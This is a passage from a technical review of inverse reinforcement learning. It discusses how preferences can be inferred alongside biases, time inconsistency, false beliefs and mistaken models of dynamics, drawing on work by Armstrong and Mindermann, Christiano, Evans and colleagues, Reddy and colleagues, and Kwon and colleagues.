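Human biases vary in detailed ways. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner-reward pair would have to include the size of this bias for each product and each person. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people who answered a puzzle about gambles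 sometimes changed their minds about which answer was rational. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple method of extracting preferences from behaviour without finding one.

These arguments are weaker than the proof of the first theorem. The detail in human biases shows that the reasonable pair is long, but not that it is longer than the shortest program for human behaviour, which is also complicated. Perhaps the shortest way to generate what people do is to simulate creatures with roughly human desires and failings. The degenerate pairs, which contain a program for the policy, would then contain the reasonable pair and be slightly longer than it.

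A slight difference in complexity can matter a great deal. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program length halves the probability. If a degenerate pair takes 20 more bits to specify than the reasonable one, it starts with about a millionth of the weight, although 20 bits is a trivial length for a program. Armstrong and Mindermann count the two pairs as comparably complex in their theorem as long as the difference stays below a constant they "feel is intuitively low enough".

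The result also depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the reasonable pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by considering only "reasonable" ones, in which the conversions above are short, but they acknowledge that "reasonable" has no settled definition here.

The failure of past searches isn't strong evidence either, since nobody has found a short program for human behaviour. A similar construction works in physics, where a set of "laws" that lists every event, starting from nothing, fits the history of the universe, yet physicists still trust simple laws.

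A planner and reward together determine more than the behaviour does, because they also determine how large a mistake the person is making in each state. Unless some short program can calculate those mistakes from the behaviour, the reasonable pair needs a longer description to include them. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) expresses the difference using entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits: $H(R,p) > H(\pi)$. In the smoking example, with 16 rewards and $4^{16}$ planners all equally likely, the pair has 36 bits of uncertainty and the complete policy supplies 2 of them. The observer therefore needs 34 more bits to identify the pair, but the inequality doesn't show that the reasonable pair has a longer description than its rivals.

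None of these objections applies to the mirror image. Its description is only two minus signs longer than the original, or no longer at all in a language where finding a minimum takes as many symbols as finding a maximum. So even if the conjecture is false, an observer can't tell from simplicity alone whether the demonstrator wants something or its opposite.

Assuming full knowledge of the policy is also unrealistic, but it mostly strengthens the result, because an observer with less data is no better placed. Accurate predictions in new situations would not single out the genuine reward either, because any predictor can be built into a degenerate pair that gives a reward of 1 to whatever the predictor outputs.

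### Christiano on modelling mistakes

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had reached a similar worry from a more practical direction in his 2015 essay *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He imagined a program with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after every possible sequence of observations. The program has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considered this problem wide open, even for a person making simple decisions in a toy universe.

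Christiano's central point is that IRL can improve on imitation only through its model of the expert's mistakes. A perfectly accurate model of an expert reproduces the expert, mistakes included. To do better than the expert, a program has to discard the mistaken parts of the behaviour, and it relies on its model of the mistakes to identify them. Researchers can't improve that model in the usual way, by making it predict behaviour more accurately, because predictive accuracy doesn't separate the good part of a decision from the bad. Christiano doubted that writing down how humans depart from rationality would be any easier than writing down a complete model of human behaviour.

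He accepts that simple models of error work in narrow tasks such as driving from one point to another, where people are nearly rational, but he doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company. He also rejects asking what the brain is optimising for, because the most likely principled answer is reproduction, and nobody wants a helper to maximise that. Armstrong and Mindermann make the same objection to theories that redefine biases as good solutions to the problems our ancestors faced.

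Models of bias in 2015 mostly treated it as random noise. Researchers now have much better ones, but these only partly answer Christiano, because someone still has to decide which departures count as biases. His argument is also not a proof, and he leaves open that cognitive science may answer the question, though he thinks it more likely to show that the question has no clear meaning.

### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

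People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Every IRL method needs some assumption of this kind. Near-optimality is one, and it rules out the mirror image because a Boltzmann planner with positive $\beta$ never prefers the worse action.

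Gorman and Armstrong give examples of everyday assumptions, such as that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry. They think a program cannot learn human values without supervision and needs at least a few labelled examples.

Gorman and Armstrong also built a simulated video recommender that shows why it matters which features are labelled as tastes and which as weaknesses. Each video matches a user's tastes and their weaknesses, such as a susceptibility to cliff-hangers, to different degrees. If $\Delta_R$ is the size of the mismatch with tastes and $\Delta_p$ the size of the mismatch with weaknesses, the user watches to the end with probability $e^{-\Delta_R^2-\Delta_p^2}$, but the value of the video to the user is $10 - 100\Delta_R^2$. A video with $\Delta_R^2 = 0$ and $\Delta_p^2 = 0.3$ has a 74 per cent chance of being watched to the end and is worth 10.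 If the two numbers are swapped, the chance stays at 74 per cent but the value drops to −20. The viewing record is the same whichever features someone labels as tastes. In the simulation, a recommender that knew everything about the user and aimed only for completed views got them about 77 per cent of the time and left the user with an average value of about −2.4. One that chose the best match to the user's tastes got completed views about 46 per cent of the time and gave the user an average value of about +3. They built the symmetry between tastes and weaknesses into the viewing model, so these numbers illustrate the problem but don't measure it in real viewers.

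The demonstrator's internal workings are another possible source of information. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls a confident opponent, Bob. She may want to win money and be judging by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be judging by his confidence. These opposite rewards lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, someone could read in her code whether she estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether she calls when those chances are high or low. But this requires the further assumption that the variable named "probability of winning" really represents that probability, which is much harder to check in a brain.

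Asking the person what they want doesn't by itself solve the problem, because an answer is also an action, and a complete policy already includes everything the person would say. A statement like "I wish I could quit" is evidence about the reward only if the observer assumes that people are usually sincere about what they want and know it reasonably well. Most people would accept this modest assumption, but the observer can't derive it from the behaviour.

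It is unclear how many such assumptions an observer would need. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes two possibilities. In the optimistic one, a few labelled examples of biases and preferences teach a program roughly what these words mean, and it can then learn the rest from psychology papers and fiction. In the pessimistic one, the brain uses much of the same machinery for biases and preferences. Armstrong argues that anchoring, the bias in the social security experiment, is formally very close to a taste. A program would then learn categories that fit the labelled examples but misclassify other cases, and a more intelligent program would have the same problem.

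Restricting the planner to a few parameters recovers some information, but sometimes not enough. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models how people choose the better of two chatbot answers. The log-odds of choosing the first answer are $\eta + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the true difference in quality, $\beta$ is the person's attention to that comparison, and $\eta$ is a default, such as a habit of choosing the longer answer. If $\eta$ can take any value for each comparison, every possible reward fits the data. If $\eta$ is always zero and $\beta$ is never negative, a reward fits only if it puts the more popular answer first in each pair. The size of the difference remains unknown. When people choose one answer 73 per cent of the time, the log-odds are about 1, which could mean a difference of 1 with full attention or a difference of 10 with a tenth of the attention. Neither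 more labels nor a prior over rewards can separate these cases, because both produce the same choices.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a similar result for a bias with only two parameters. Their user repeatedly chooses between options with unknown chances of success, like a row of slot machines, and perceives a fixed fraction of successes and a fixed fraction of failures as successes. To a user who notices every win but mistakes half of all losses for wins, machines that pay out 20 and 60 per cent of the time seem to pay out 60 and 80 per cent of the time. An unbiased user with the same initial beliefs and way of choosing, playing machines that actually pay out 60 and 80 per cent of the time, would produce the same distribution of choices, however long the observer watched. Because the observer doesn't know the real payout rates, it confuses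 the bias with different payout rates rather than a different reward. Biechy and colleagues prove that no test based only on the choices can do better than guessing in the worse of the two cases.

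## How are time inconsistency and false beliefs inferred together with preferences?

An observer who cannot identify the planner from behaviour alone can restrict the possible planners beforehand. Evans and colleagues hand-specify a small family of Boltzmann planners that may also hold false beliefs or discount hyperbolically. This helps exclude degenerate pairs of planner and reward function, because no planner in the family seeks the lowest reward and the only one that ignores rewards moves at random. They also attach rewards to restaurants rather than single steps, so no reward function can simply reward each step the person took.

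### The Naive walker and the Sophisticated walker

The setting is a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. One branch, D1, is slightly closer to the walker's starting point. The other, D2, stands beside the shortest route to the café. The value of a step depends on a delay $d$, which counts how many steps ahead of the present the walker is imagining:

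$$\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a] = \frac{1}{1+kd}\,r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{s',d+1}[a']\big], \qquad C(a;s,d) \propto e^{\beta\,\mathrm{EU}_{s,d}[a]}.$$

Here $\mathrm{EU}$ is expected utility, $C$ is the probability of choosing an action, and $k$ sets how steeply the walker discounts, with no discounting at $k=0$. The state $s'$ is where the step leads, and $a'$ is what the walker expects to do there. Whenever the walker actually moves, $d$ is 0.

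The two kinds of time-inconsistent walker differ only in how they predict $a'$. A *Naive* walker draws it from $C(s', d+1)$, expecting its future self to evaluate options as it does now. A *Sophisticated* walker draws it from $C(s', 0)$ because it knows the delay will be 0 again when it chooses $a'$.

Suppose $k=1$, donuts are worth 4, the café is worth 7, and steps cost nothing. The corner beside D2 is five steps from the start.

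| Destination | Steps | Value seen from the start |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | 5 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| D2 | 6 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| Café, past D2 | 8 | 7/9 = 0.78 |
| Café, long way round | 9 | 7/10 = 0.70 |

The Naive walker imagines itself at the corner with $d=5$, where the donuts are worth 0.57 and the café 0.78. It therefore expects to walk past the donuts and takes the short route. When it reaches the corner, $d$ is 0, so the donuts one step away are worth 4/2 = 2 and the café three steps away is worth 7/4 = 1.75. It eats at D2, although it could have had the same donuts sooner at D1.

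The Sophisticated walker evaluates the choice at the corner with $d=0$ and correctly predicts that it will give in to the donuts, so it values the short route at only 0.57. The long route, at 0.70, is worth slightly more than D1, so the walker takes it to avoid the temptation. Without the long route, it would go straight to D1.

A time-consistent planner without noise would take neither path, as the online book *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, 2016) points out about a nearly identical map. Both paths are therefore systematic mistakes that an observer can recognise. In the full model, each restaurant gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, which the book describes as how good the food tastes and how good the person feels afterwards. A restaurant whose reward comes mostly on arrival is especially tempting at close range.

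### A walker who doesn't know the noodle shop is closed

To allow for false beliefs, Evans and colleagues replace the known state $s$ with a probability distribution $p(s)$ over the possible states, such as "the noodle shop is open" and "the noodle shop is closed". When the walker makes an observation $o$, it updates the distribution by Bayes' rule, $p(s|o) \propto p(s)\,p(o|s)$. It then averages the value of each action over what it believes:

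$$\mathrm{EU}_{p(s),o,d}[a] = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim p(s|o)}\Big[\frac{1}{1+kd}\,r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s',o',a'}\big[\mathrm{EU}_{p(s|o),o',d+1}[a']\big]\Big].$$

The walker therefore reasons well from starting beliefs that may be false. It can be wrong about which state it is in, but it always knows what its steps do. A demonstrator with wrong beliefs about how actions work needs a different model.

Suppose the noodle shop is on the long route, six steps from the start, and is also worth 7. It is closed, but the walker is 90 per cent sure that it's open. The long route is now worth 0.9 × 7/7 + 0.1 × 7/10 = 0.97, more than the short route's 0.78. The walker sets off for noodles, finds the shop closed and carries on to the café, taking the same path as the Sophisticated walker avoiding donuts.

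If the walker is instead certain the shop is closed, the value it places on noodles doesn't affect its path, so the path gives no evidence about whether it likes them.

### Writing the walker as a program

The observer describes a possible walker by five components,

$$\theta = (p(s),\, r,\, Y,\, k,\, \beta),$$

which are its initial beliefs, its rewards, its type, its discount rate and its noise level. The type $Y$ says whether the walker discounts at all and, if so, whether it is Naive or Sophisticated. The observer then applies Bayes' rule as before, but to the whole of $\theta$ and not only to the rewards. The likelihood multiplies the probabilities of the steps actually taken, each with the delay at 0, because longer delays exist only in the walker's imagination. Evans and colleagues give each component an independent uniform prior over a bounded interval.

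The walker is a program in WebPPL, a *probabilistic programming* language, in which programs can draw random values and the language computes the probability of each result. The program has two functions that call each other. One chooses an action, giving more weight to actions with higher expected utility. The other computes that expected utility by simulating one step and calling the first function to choose the next action, with the delay increased by one. Turning the Naive walker into the Sophisticated one only requires replacing "delay plus one" with 0 in that call. The inference procedure stays the same, so a researcher who can write a bias as a program doesn't need to derive a new algorithm to infer it.

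For inference, Evans and colleagues restrict each continuous component to a fixed set of values, and the program scores every combination. Dynamic programming avoids much repeated planning by storing results that the program will need again. The answer is exact for the chosen grid of values, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Three kinds of restaurant with two rewards each, one belief, $k$ and $\beta$ make nine quantities. With ten values each, there are a billion combinations for each type, and the program must solve a planning problem for every combination.

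### What the observer concludes from a walk

Evans and colleagues first give the observer the path to D2 and tell it that the walker knows which restaurants are open. The observer concludes that the walker is either very noisy or Naive. A Naive walker must value the café more than the donuts, because it set off towards the café, but not by enough to resist the donuts. With the numbers above, the café must be worth between 6 and 8 to this walker.

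The prior affects how the observer divides its belief between noise and naivety. Suppose the café is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10. A Naive walker then takes this path one time in five, while a walker who turns at random at four two-way corners takes it one time in 16. An observer that starts with even odds on these two walkers ends up 76 per cent sure that the walker is Naive, but one that starts out thinking random walkers are five times as common ends up only 39 per cent sure.

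The second example uses the detour, with the noodle shop closed and the observer unsure what the walker knows. Avoiding donuts, hoping for noodles and noise can each explain the detour, and the posterior captures how these explanations constrain each other. If the walker probably believed the shop was open, it probably likes noodles. If it was avoiding donuts, only some combinations of café value and discount rate fit. In the street example, a café worth 5 doesn't fit the detour at any $k$, because the walker would never choose the long way. A café worth 9 fits only if $k$ is above about 1.67, because a walker who discounts less could safely have walked past D2.

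In the third example's three episodes, the walker eats at the donut store twice and takes the detour to the café once. An observer that allows only time-consistent planning infers that the walker prefers donuts, as the meal counts suggest. It must then treat the detour as noise, so its predictions of later choices are close to random. The observer that allows for time inconsistency gives a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that the walker prefers the café.

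The reversal is striking, but the conclusion is weak. If both restaurants have the same prior range, the probability starts at 0.5, so the three walks have changed it very little. It rises as the observer's prior gives less weight to very noisy walkers, and Evans and colleagues have no independent evidence for what that weight should be.

The example also assumes that the undiscounted rewards are what the walker really prefers. Most people would agree for someone trying to eat fewer donuts. But this is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, since the walker would behave the same way if its true values were those it has when standing outside the donut store.

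### Do people read the walks the same way?

Evans and colleagues compared the observer's inferences with those of human judges because nobody knows the true preferences of an imaginary walker. They reasoned that people have plenty of practice working out what others want in familiar situations.

In the first experiment, 120 people watched two episodes suggesting that the walker liked the café, then saw it take either the path to D2 or the detour. They rated the plausibility of four explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the path to D2 and avoiding temptation highest for the detour, above explanations such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk. However, the instructions had ruled out false beliefs, and the earlier episodes had made a simple taste for donuts unlikely. The result therefore shows that people accept temptation as an explanation when the main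 alternatives have been ruled out or made unlikely.

In the second experiment, people saw one walk, with no earlier episodes and no information about what the walker knew, and wrote their own explanations. Thirty-one people explained the path to D2 and 40 explained the detour. Evans and colleagues sorted the answers into categories and matched each category to a property of $\theta$. For instance, they matched "He did not know there was a closer location" to a belief below 0.15 that D1 was open. For each walk, they then compared how often people gave each kind of explanation with how probable the walk was under the matching property.

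In both cases, people and the observer agreed on the three highest-scoring properties and ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences above time inconsistency. The observer does so because even a walker known to be Naive takes the path to D2 only if its rewards fall in a narrow range, while a walker who doesn't know about D1 would take it under many different rewards. The joint fit therefore doesn't infer a bias whenever one could explain the behaviour, which counts in its favour.

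In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes and judged which restaurant the walker preferred. Twenty-seven of them (54 per cent) chose the café, which Evans and colleagues compare with the observer's 59 per cent. They report a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 7 points, but if each person gave one answer, 7 points is about one standard error and the 95 per cent interval is about plus or minus 14. An even split is well within either margin, so the result is poor evidence that people lean towards the café. It does show that many people don't simply count meals, since the walker ate at the donut store in two of the three episodes.

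None of these experiments can show that the inferred preferences are correct, because people and the program could make the same mistake. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and make finding an alternative to human judgement a priority for later work. But if Armstrong and Mindermann are right that distinguishing biases from preferences requires human assumptions, agreement with human judges matters more here than in most problems, because it shows that the program's list of biases roughly matches the one people use to explain each other's behaviour.

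### Learning from someone who leaves it to the last day

*Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* applies the same method to procrastination. A person has about ten days to finish a task. Doing the work has a utility of −1, and the reward $R$ comes a day later, reduced by 0.1 for every day of waiting. Someone with $R=4$ who doesn't discount would work on the first day, for a total utility of 3, because waiting a day would reduce the total to 2.9.

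To a Naive discounter with $k=2$, working today is worth −1 + 4/3 = 0.33, but working tomorrow seems to be worth −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45. So the person waits, and the next morning waiting looks better again. By the last possible day, waiting has reduced the reward to 3.2. Working is then worth −1 + 3.2/3 = 0.07, slightly better than never working, so the person finally starts.

The book compares two observers who watch someone wait until the last day and then work. One assumes time-consistent planning with Boltzmann noise, while the other also allows Naive discounting with $k$ up to 4. Both consider eight possible rewards, and only the smallest, 0.5, is less than the disutility of the work.

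With two days left, the observer that assumes consistent planning is almost certain that the person doesn't care enough about the task, and gives a probability of 0.005 that they will do it at the last minute. The observer that allows discounting gives about 0.2, which is still fairly low because its prior includes consistent planners who don't care and discounters too impatient to work even on the last day.

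When the person does the work after all, the model that assumes time consistency now has to infer both that the reward is much larger than the effort and that the person's choices are so noisy that they missed a good option day after day. The model that allows for time inconsistency raises its estimate of the reward and barely changes its estimate of the noise. This difference affects later predictions, because a very high noise estimate implies erratic behavior in everything the person does. The person in this test is invented, so the comparison shows how the assumptions lead to different conclusions but not how often real procrastinators fit the model.

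### Walkers with limited time to think

The book calls hyperbolic discounting a *bias* because a simple computer program could easily avoid it. People also have *bounds*, such as limited memory and time, which would make any planner fail on a large enough problem. Evans and colleagues studied such planners in a workshop paper, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* (2015), and the book adds a bound $C$ to the description $\theta$ of the demonstrator.

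A *Reward-myopic* agent ignores rewards more than $C$ steps away, as the short-sighted walker did. In the book's example, someone chooses repeatedly between a box that always contains chocolate and an unopened box that either always contains champagne, with probability 0.3, or is always empty. Champagne is worth 20. The observer sees the person choose chocolate and wants to infer how much they like it.

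If there are $n$ choices in total and chocolate is worth $c$, a perfect planner gets $cn$ by staying with chocolate. Trying the other box first gets $0.3 \times 20n + 0.7c(n-1)$ on average, since the person can go back to chocolate if the box is empty. Staying with chocolate is better only if

$$c > \frac{6n}{0.3n+0.7}.$$

A perfect planner passes up the other box only if chocolate is worth more than 9.2 when there are two choices, or more than 16.2 when there are ten. So when people don't explore, an observer that assumes perfect planning must infer that those with more choices ahead of them like chocolate more. A person who looks only one choice ahead passes up the other box whenever chocolate is worth more than 6, however many choices remain. An observer that allows for myopia can therefore explain the same behaviour with a lower value for chocolate, and it infers short look-ahead slightly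 more strongly as the number of choices grows.

An *Update-myopic* agent counts all future rewards but assumes that it will stop learning after $C$ steps. Suppose a tourist knows a restaurant of quality 3. There are two others a few blocks away, one of quality 5 and one of quality 0, but the tourist doesn't know which is which. They could pick the good one by walking there and looking inside. But if the walk is longer than $C$ steps, they plan as if they would have to choose blindly when they arrived. A blind choice is worth 2.5 on average, so they settle for the 3. An observer that assumed good planning might infer that the tourist doesn't care much about food. The book cites evidence that a myopic-updating model fits human choices well in simple slot-machine tasks.

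### The trouble with a list

The main limitation of this approach is that the observer can find only the biases that someone has already included in its model. The model covers walkers who discount hyperbolically, hold false beliefs or look only a few steps ahead, but a walker who forgets where the café is would look noisy, ignorant or impatient, depending on the prior. The essay *What are biases, anyway?* makes the related point that people use "bias" for such different things that none of the essay's toy models of biased agents seems to work for all of them.

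Even for one behaviour, the list can contain the wrong cause. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe people who are perfectly patient but see the future unclearly. They receive a noisy impression of a future reward and combine it with their prior expectations, which pulls the estimate towards the average. If the prior average is zero and the variance of the noise grows in proportion to the delay $t$, the estimate shrinks on average by

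$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha t},$$

where $\alpha$ is the ratio of the noise variance per unit of delay to the prior variance. This is the same formula that Evans and colleagues use for discounting. It also produces the same reversals of preference, so an observer that attributes them to temptation could be mistaken.

Behaviour can reveal one difference between temptation and poor foresight. People in Gabaix and Laibson's model don't want to restrict their future choices, because they don't have a self-control problem. A Sophisticated discounter does want to, and the detour around D2 is a way to do it. The detour is therefore better evidence of temptation than the path to D2, provided the observer can rule out a hidden wish for noodles. A helper would offer a tempted person some way to commit in advance, but would offer a person with poor foresight better information.

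*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) models temptation differently, treating decisions as the product of a fast, automatic system and a slow, deliberate one. Standard IRL infers the wrong goals from such agents and can recommend interventions that leave them worse off, while an IRL algorithm adapted to the two systems infers their goals correctly. The adapted algorithm succeeds because the right structure is built into the observer, as it is when the hyperbolic model is applied to hyperbolic walkers. This doesn't show which structure fits a real person.

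The worlds are also tiny, and enumeration makes them hard to enlarge. Evans and colleagues named more realistic domains and a better standard for judging results as the two priorities for later work. Some recent models handle richer behaviour but simplify the problem in other ways. The attention-aware model of simulated drivers takes the reward as known. Researchers have also used 100 steps or fewer to infer how quickly a simulated navigator forgets, but the unknown there was the memory limit, not the reward. Anyone extending the original programs would first have to replace the software, since WebPPL is no longer actively maintained and the book runs on a version frozen in 2019, according to GitPedia's *Agentmodels.org* (2026).

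## How is a demonstrator's wrong model of the world inferred together with the reward?

Besides not knowing which shop is open, people can misjudge how the world responds to their actions. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) gives the examples of hitting a tennis ball into the net and skidding on an icy road, and cites an older experiment in which people tended to ignore or underestimate inertia. Someone like this may be planning well, but for a world with different physics. If the observer could infer the physics the person assumed, the actions would look near-optimal and ordinary IRL could recover the reward.

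### A wrong belief or a strong wish

Suppose a walker can eat at a café worth 4, or cross a frozen pond to a restaurant worth 10. The ice holds only 30 per cent of the time, and anyone who falls in gets nothing. The walker believes that it holds 90 per cent of the time, so crossing seems worth 9. If the walker chooses by a softmax rule at temperature 1, they cross 99 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes that the walker knows the true odds concludes that the restaurant is worth 30, because 0.3 times 30 gives the same expected value of 9.

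An observer who lets both the belief and the value vary can infer only their product, because the choice depends only on that product. A second destination would help separate them. Suppose there is also a bakery across the pond, and the observer knows it is worth 5 to the walker.

| Believed chance that the ice holds | Restaurant worth | Crosses for the restaurant | Crosses for the bakery |
|---|---|---|---|
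| 90% | 10 | 99% | 62% |
| 60% | 15 | 99% | 27% |
| 30% | 30 | 99% | 8% |

Because the observer already knows the bakery's value, it can infer the demonstrator's belief from the bakery trips, then use that belief to infer the restaurant's value from the restaurant trips. If the observer had to infer the bakery's value too, each row could again fit every choice.

Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, wrote down the general problem. They distinguish the real transition probabilities $P$ from the ones the demonstrator believes, $P_A$, and treat both as unknown, along with the reward. Their demonstrator makes Boltzmann choices at temperature 1, but plans with $P_A$:

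$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_A(s'|s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}.$$

Here $V$ is a smoothed version of the maximum in the Bellman equation. Leaving out the starting state, the log-likelihood of a record of behaviour is

$$\sum_t \big[\log \pi(a_t|s_t) + \log P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\big].$$

The reward and the belief appear only in the first term, and the real probabilities only in the second. An observer who sees the walker fall in learns about the ice itself. Only the decision to cross is evidence of what the walker believes about the ice, and that decision also depends on how much the walker wants the meal.

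The usual way to maximise this likelihood is gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts every unknown slightly to make the recorded actions more probable. The fit can raise an action's $Q$, and so its probability, either by raising the rewards the action leads to or by shifting $P_A$ so that the action seems to lead to better states. According to *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which extends this kind of estimation to larger problems, estimating the reward and $P_A$ together requires some regularisation, an extra term that penalises implausible answers. Without it, the fit cannot distinguish a high reward from falsely optimistic beliefs about the dynamics.

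### When the demonstrator is assumed to be right

Herman and colleagues mainly wanted to learn from less data. Experts mostly visit the states they want to be in, so a record of their behaviour contains few examples of what happens elsewhere. But if an expert keeps taking detours around a forest, that suggests the forest is hard to cross, even though the record contains no attempt to cross it.

One test of this method used a grid made from a satellite image. Moves succeeded 80 per cent of the time in open terrain and 30 per cent of the time in forest. The simulated demonstrator valued a goal cell and light-coloured cells, which tended to be roads. The method had to learn two reward weights and 45 parameters describing the dynamics. It predicted behaviour better than two methods that estimated the dynamics separately, and needed far fewer demonstrations to do well. It also did better when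 transferred to a second map, where a traveller might need to know about places that the first demonstrator had avoided.

Herman and colleagues estimated both the reward and the dynamics in this experiment, but they set $P_A$ equal to $P$, assuming that the demonstrator knew the true dynamics. This let them use both terms of the likelihood to estimate the same probabilities. It also removes most of the difficulty in the pond example, because every observed fall counts as evidence about what the walker believes. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the method can recover a false belief. They left the difference between the two models to later work and suggested that studying it might lead to policies better than the expert's.

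### Learning the beliefs first, from known rewards

Reddy and colleagues instead let the belief differ from reality but fixed the reward while learning the belief. A user first attempts training tasks whose rewards the observer already knows. The observer uses these attempts to estimate the user's *internal dynamics*, the transition probabilities the user believes in. It then holds this estimate fixed and infers the reward on new tasks, assuming that the user's beliefs have not changed. Reddy and colleagues mention that their algorithm could in principle learn from tasks with unknown rewards, but they found that this usually made the user's actual beliefs too difficult to learn.

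To estimate the user's beliefs, the method gives each training task its own table or neural network for $Q$, while all the tasks share one model of the internal dynamics. Training maximizes the probability of the user's actions under $Q$ and penalizes $Q$ for violating the Bellman equation under the known reward and the current estimate of the dynamics. Without the penalty, $Q$ could fit the actions on its own, and the actions would not constrain the dynamics model.

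Even a known reward isn't enough if there is only one task. The program can then explain the actions by assuming that the user expected each one to lead straight to the target. Several tasks make this harder, because the same beliefs have to explain what the user does when the target is somewhere else. Reddy and colleagues also tried an *action intent prior*, which assumes that the user may have the buttons mixed up but expects only results that some button could really produce. If $a$ is the button pressed and $a^{\text{int}}$ the action the user meant, then

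$$P_A(s'|s,a) = \sum_{a^{\text{int}}} P(s'|s,a^{\text{int}})\, f(a^{\text{int}}|s,a),$$

and the program only has to learn $f$, which says how likely each intended action is.

They tested both ideas with simulated users on a seven-by-seven grid, where any of the 49 cells could be the target. One user mixed up the four direction buttons in the same way everywhere, while another mixed them up differently depending on the location. The estimates improved with more training tasks, and the first user was much easier to learn about than the second. The action intent prior helped with the first user but had mixed effects with the second. In another test, a simulated user steered a moving point as if it had no inertia, so the point overshot the target or swung back and forth around it. The program correctly learned that this user believed the keys set the point's speed, when they actually set its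 acceleration.

In the comparison most relevant to a joint fit, which used the first kind of mix-up, standard IRL assumed that the user knew what the buttons did and could not recover the reward. The two-stage method, which learned the user's beliefs first and then ran the same IRL method with them, recovered the reward accurately. A variant of Herman and colleagues' method that learned the reward and the beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues connect this to Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result. The two-stage method also had access to known rewards, which probably explains more of the gap than a better algorithm does.

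They then asked twelve people to play Lunar Lander, the game in which Hong and colleagues later found that players failed to allow for gravity. Each player tried to land at nine sites, which served as the nine tasks. The observer tried 100 random settings of the game's physics and estimated which of them the players seemed to assume. The best explanation was a game that ran more slowly than the real one.

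A helper program used this model to assist the players without knowing their reward. For every button press, it worked out where the player expected the craft to go and chose the action whose real effect came closest to that. Players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often with this help. Their agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. The researchers varied which condition came first, so practice can't explain the improvement for the half of the players who had help first.

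It is less clear that the players held a false belief, because a player who understands the physics but reacts too slowly would also seem to be playing a slower game. Unassisted players made 18 actions a minute, compared with 84 with help, and gave an average of 4.58 out of 7 when asked whether they intuitively understood the physics. Reddy and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that people who know the real dynamics may still plan with a simpler model because the real one takes too much thought. Which explanation is right matters little to a helper that only needs to know where the player is trying to go. It matters more to someone who wants to correct the player's belief, because explaining the physics wouldn't speed up slow reactions.

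The evidence that the learned beliefs improve reward inference also comes only from the simulated grid, since the study didn't test this with real people. For tasks with continuous states, the model of the beliefs had at most seven parameters, and Reddy and colleagues thought a larger model would need better regularisation.

### Inverse rational control

Neuroscientists face a similar problem with laboratory animals, which may do a task badly because they misunderstand it or because they care about something other than the reward the experimenter offers. *Inverse rational control* assumes that an animal chooses the best actions according to its own reward and model of the task, and infers both from its behaviour. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, call such behaviour rational but not optimal.

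Their test task comes from virtual-reality experiments in which an animal tries to catch a firefly. The firefly blinks once on the ground and disappears. The animal steers towards the remembered spot and gets a reward if it stops close enough. The moving ground texture shows the animal roughly how fast it is going, but there are no landmarks, so it has to track its position by adding up its movements. An animal that thinks it moves more slowly than it does will go too far. One that stops short may be overestimating its speed, or it may be avoiding the effort of moving.

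The observer describes the animal by a list of parameters, $\theta$, covering the reward, the believed dynamics and the noise in the animal's senses. A second list, $\phi$, describes the real task, which the experimenter knows. The inference has two stages:

1. Kwon and colleagues train one pair of neural networks to act well for every $\theta$ in the family. The networks take $\theta$ as an input, and each practice episode uses a new random $\theta$. Afterwards the observer can look up how an animal with any given reward and beliefs would behave, without solving a new planning problem each time.
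2. The observer starts with a guess at $\theta$ and improves it by gradient ascent. It can't see what the animal perceived, so it simulates 50 possible histories of perceptions that fit the recorded movements. It then adjusts $\theta$ to make both those perceptions and the animal's actions more probable, and repeats the process.

This method estimates the reward and the demonstrator's beliefs together. Kwon and colleagues justify this by restricting the candidate models to ones that share a structure taken from the physics of the task and differ only in their parameter values. They also chose a task they considered simple enough for a feasible amount of data to constrain the model. With 500 trials of about 5 to 15 time steps each, the estimates closely matched the true parameters.

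This is the clearest case of a successful joint fit among these methods, but the demonstrator was a simulated agent from the family of agents the observer was searching. The test shows that the observer can distinguish members of this family, not that a real animal belongs to it. If an animal is tired or distracted, the method has to attribute the effects to beliefs, costs or sensory noise. Kwon and colleagues left real animals to later work, saying they first needed a case in which they knew the right answer.

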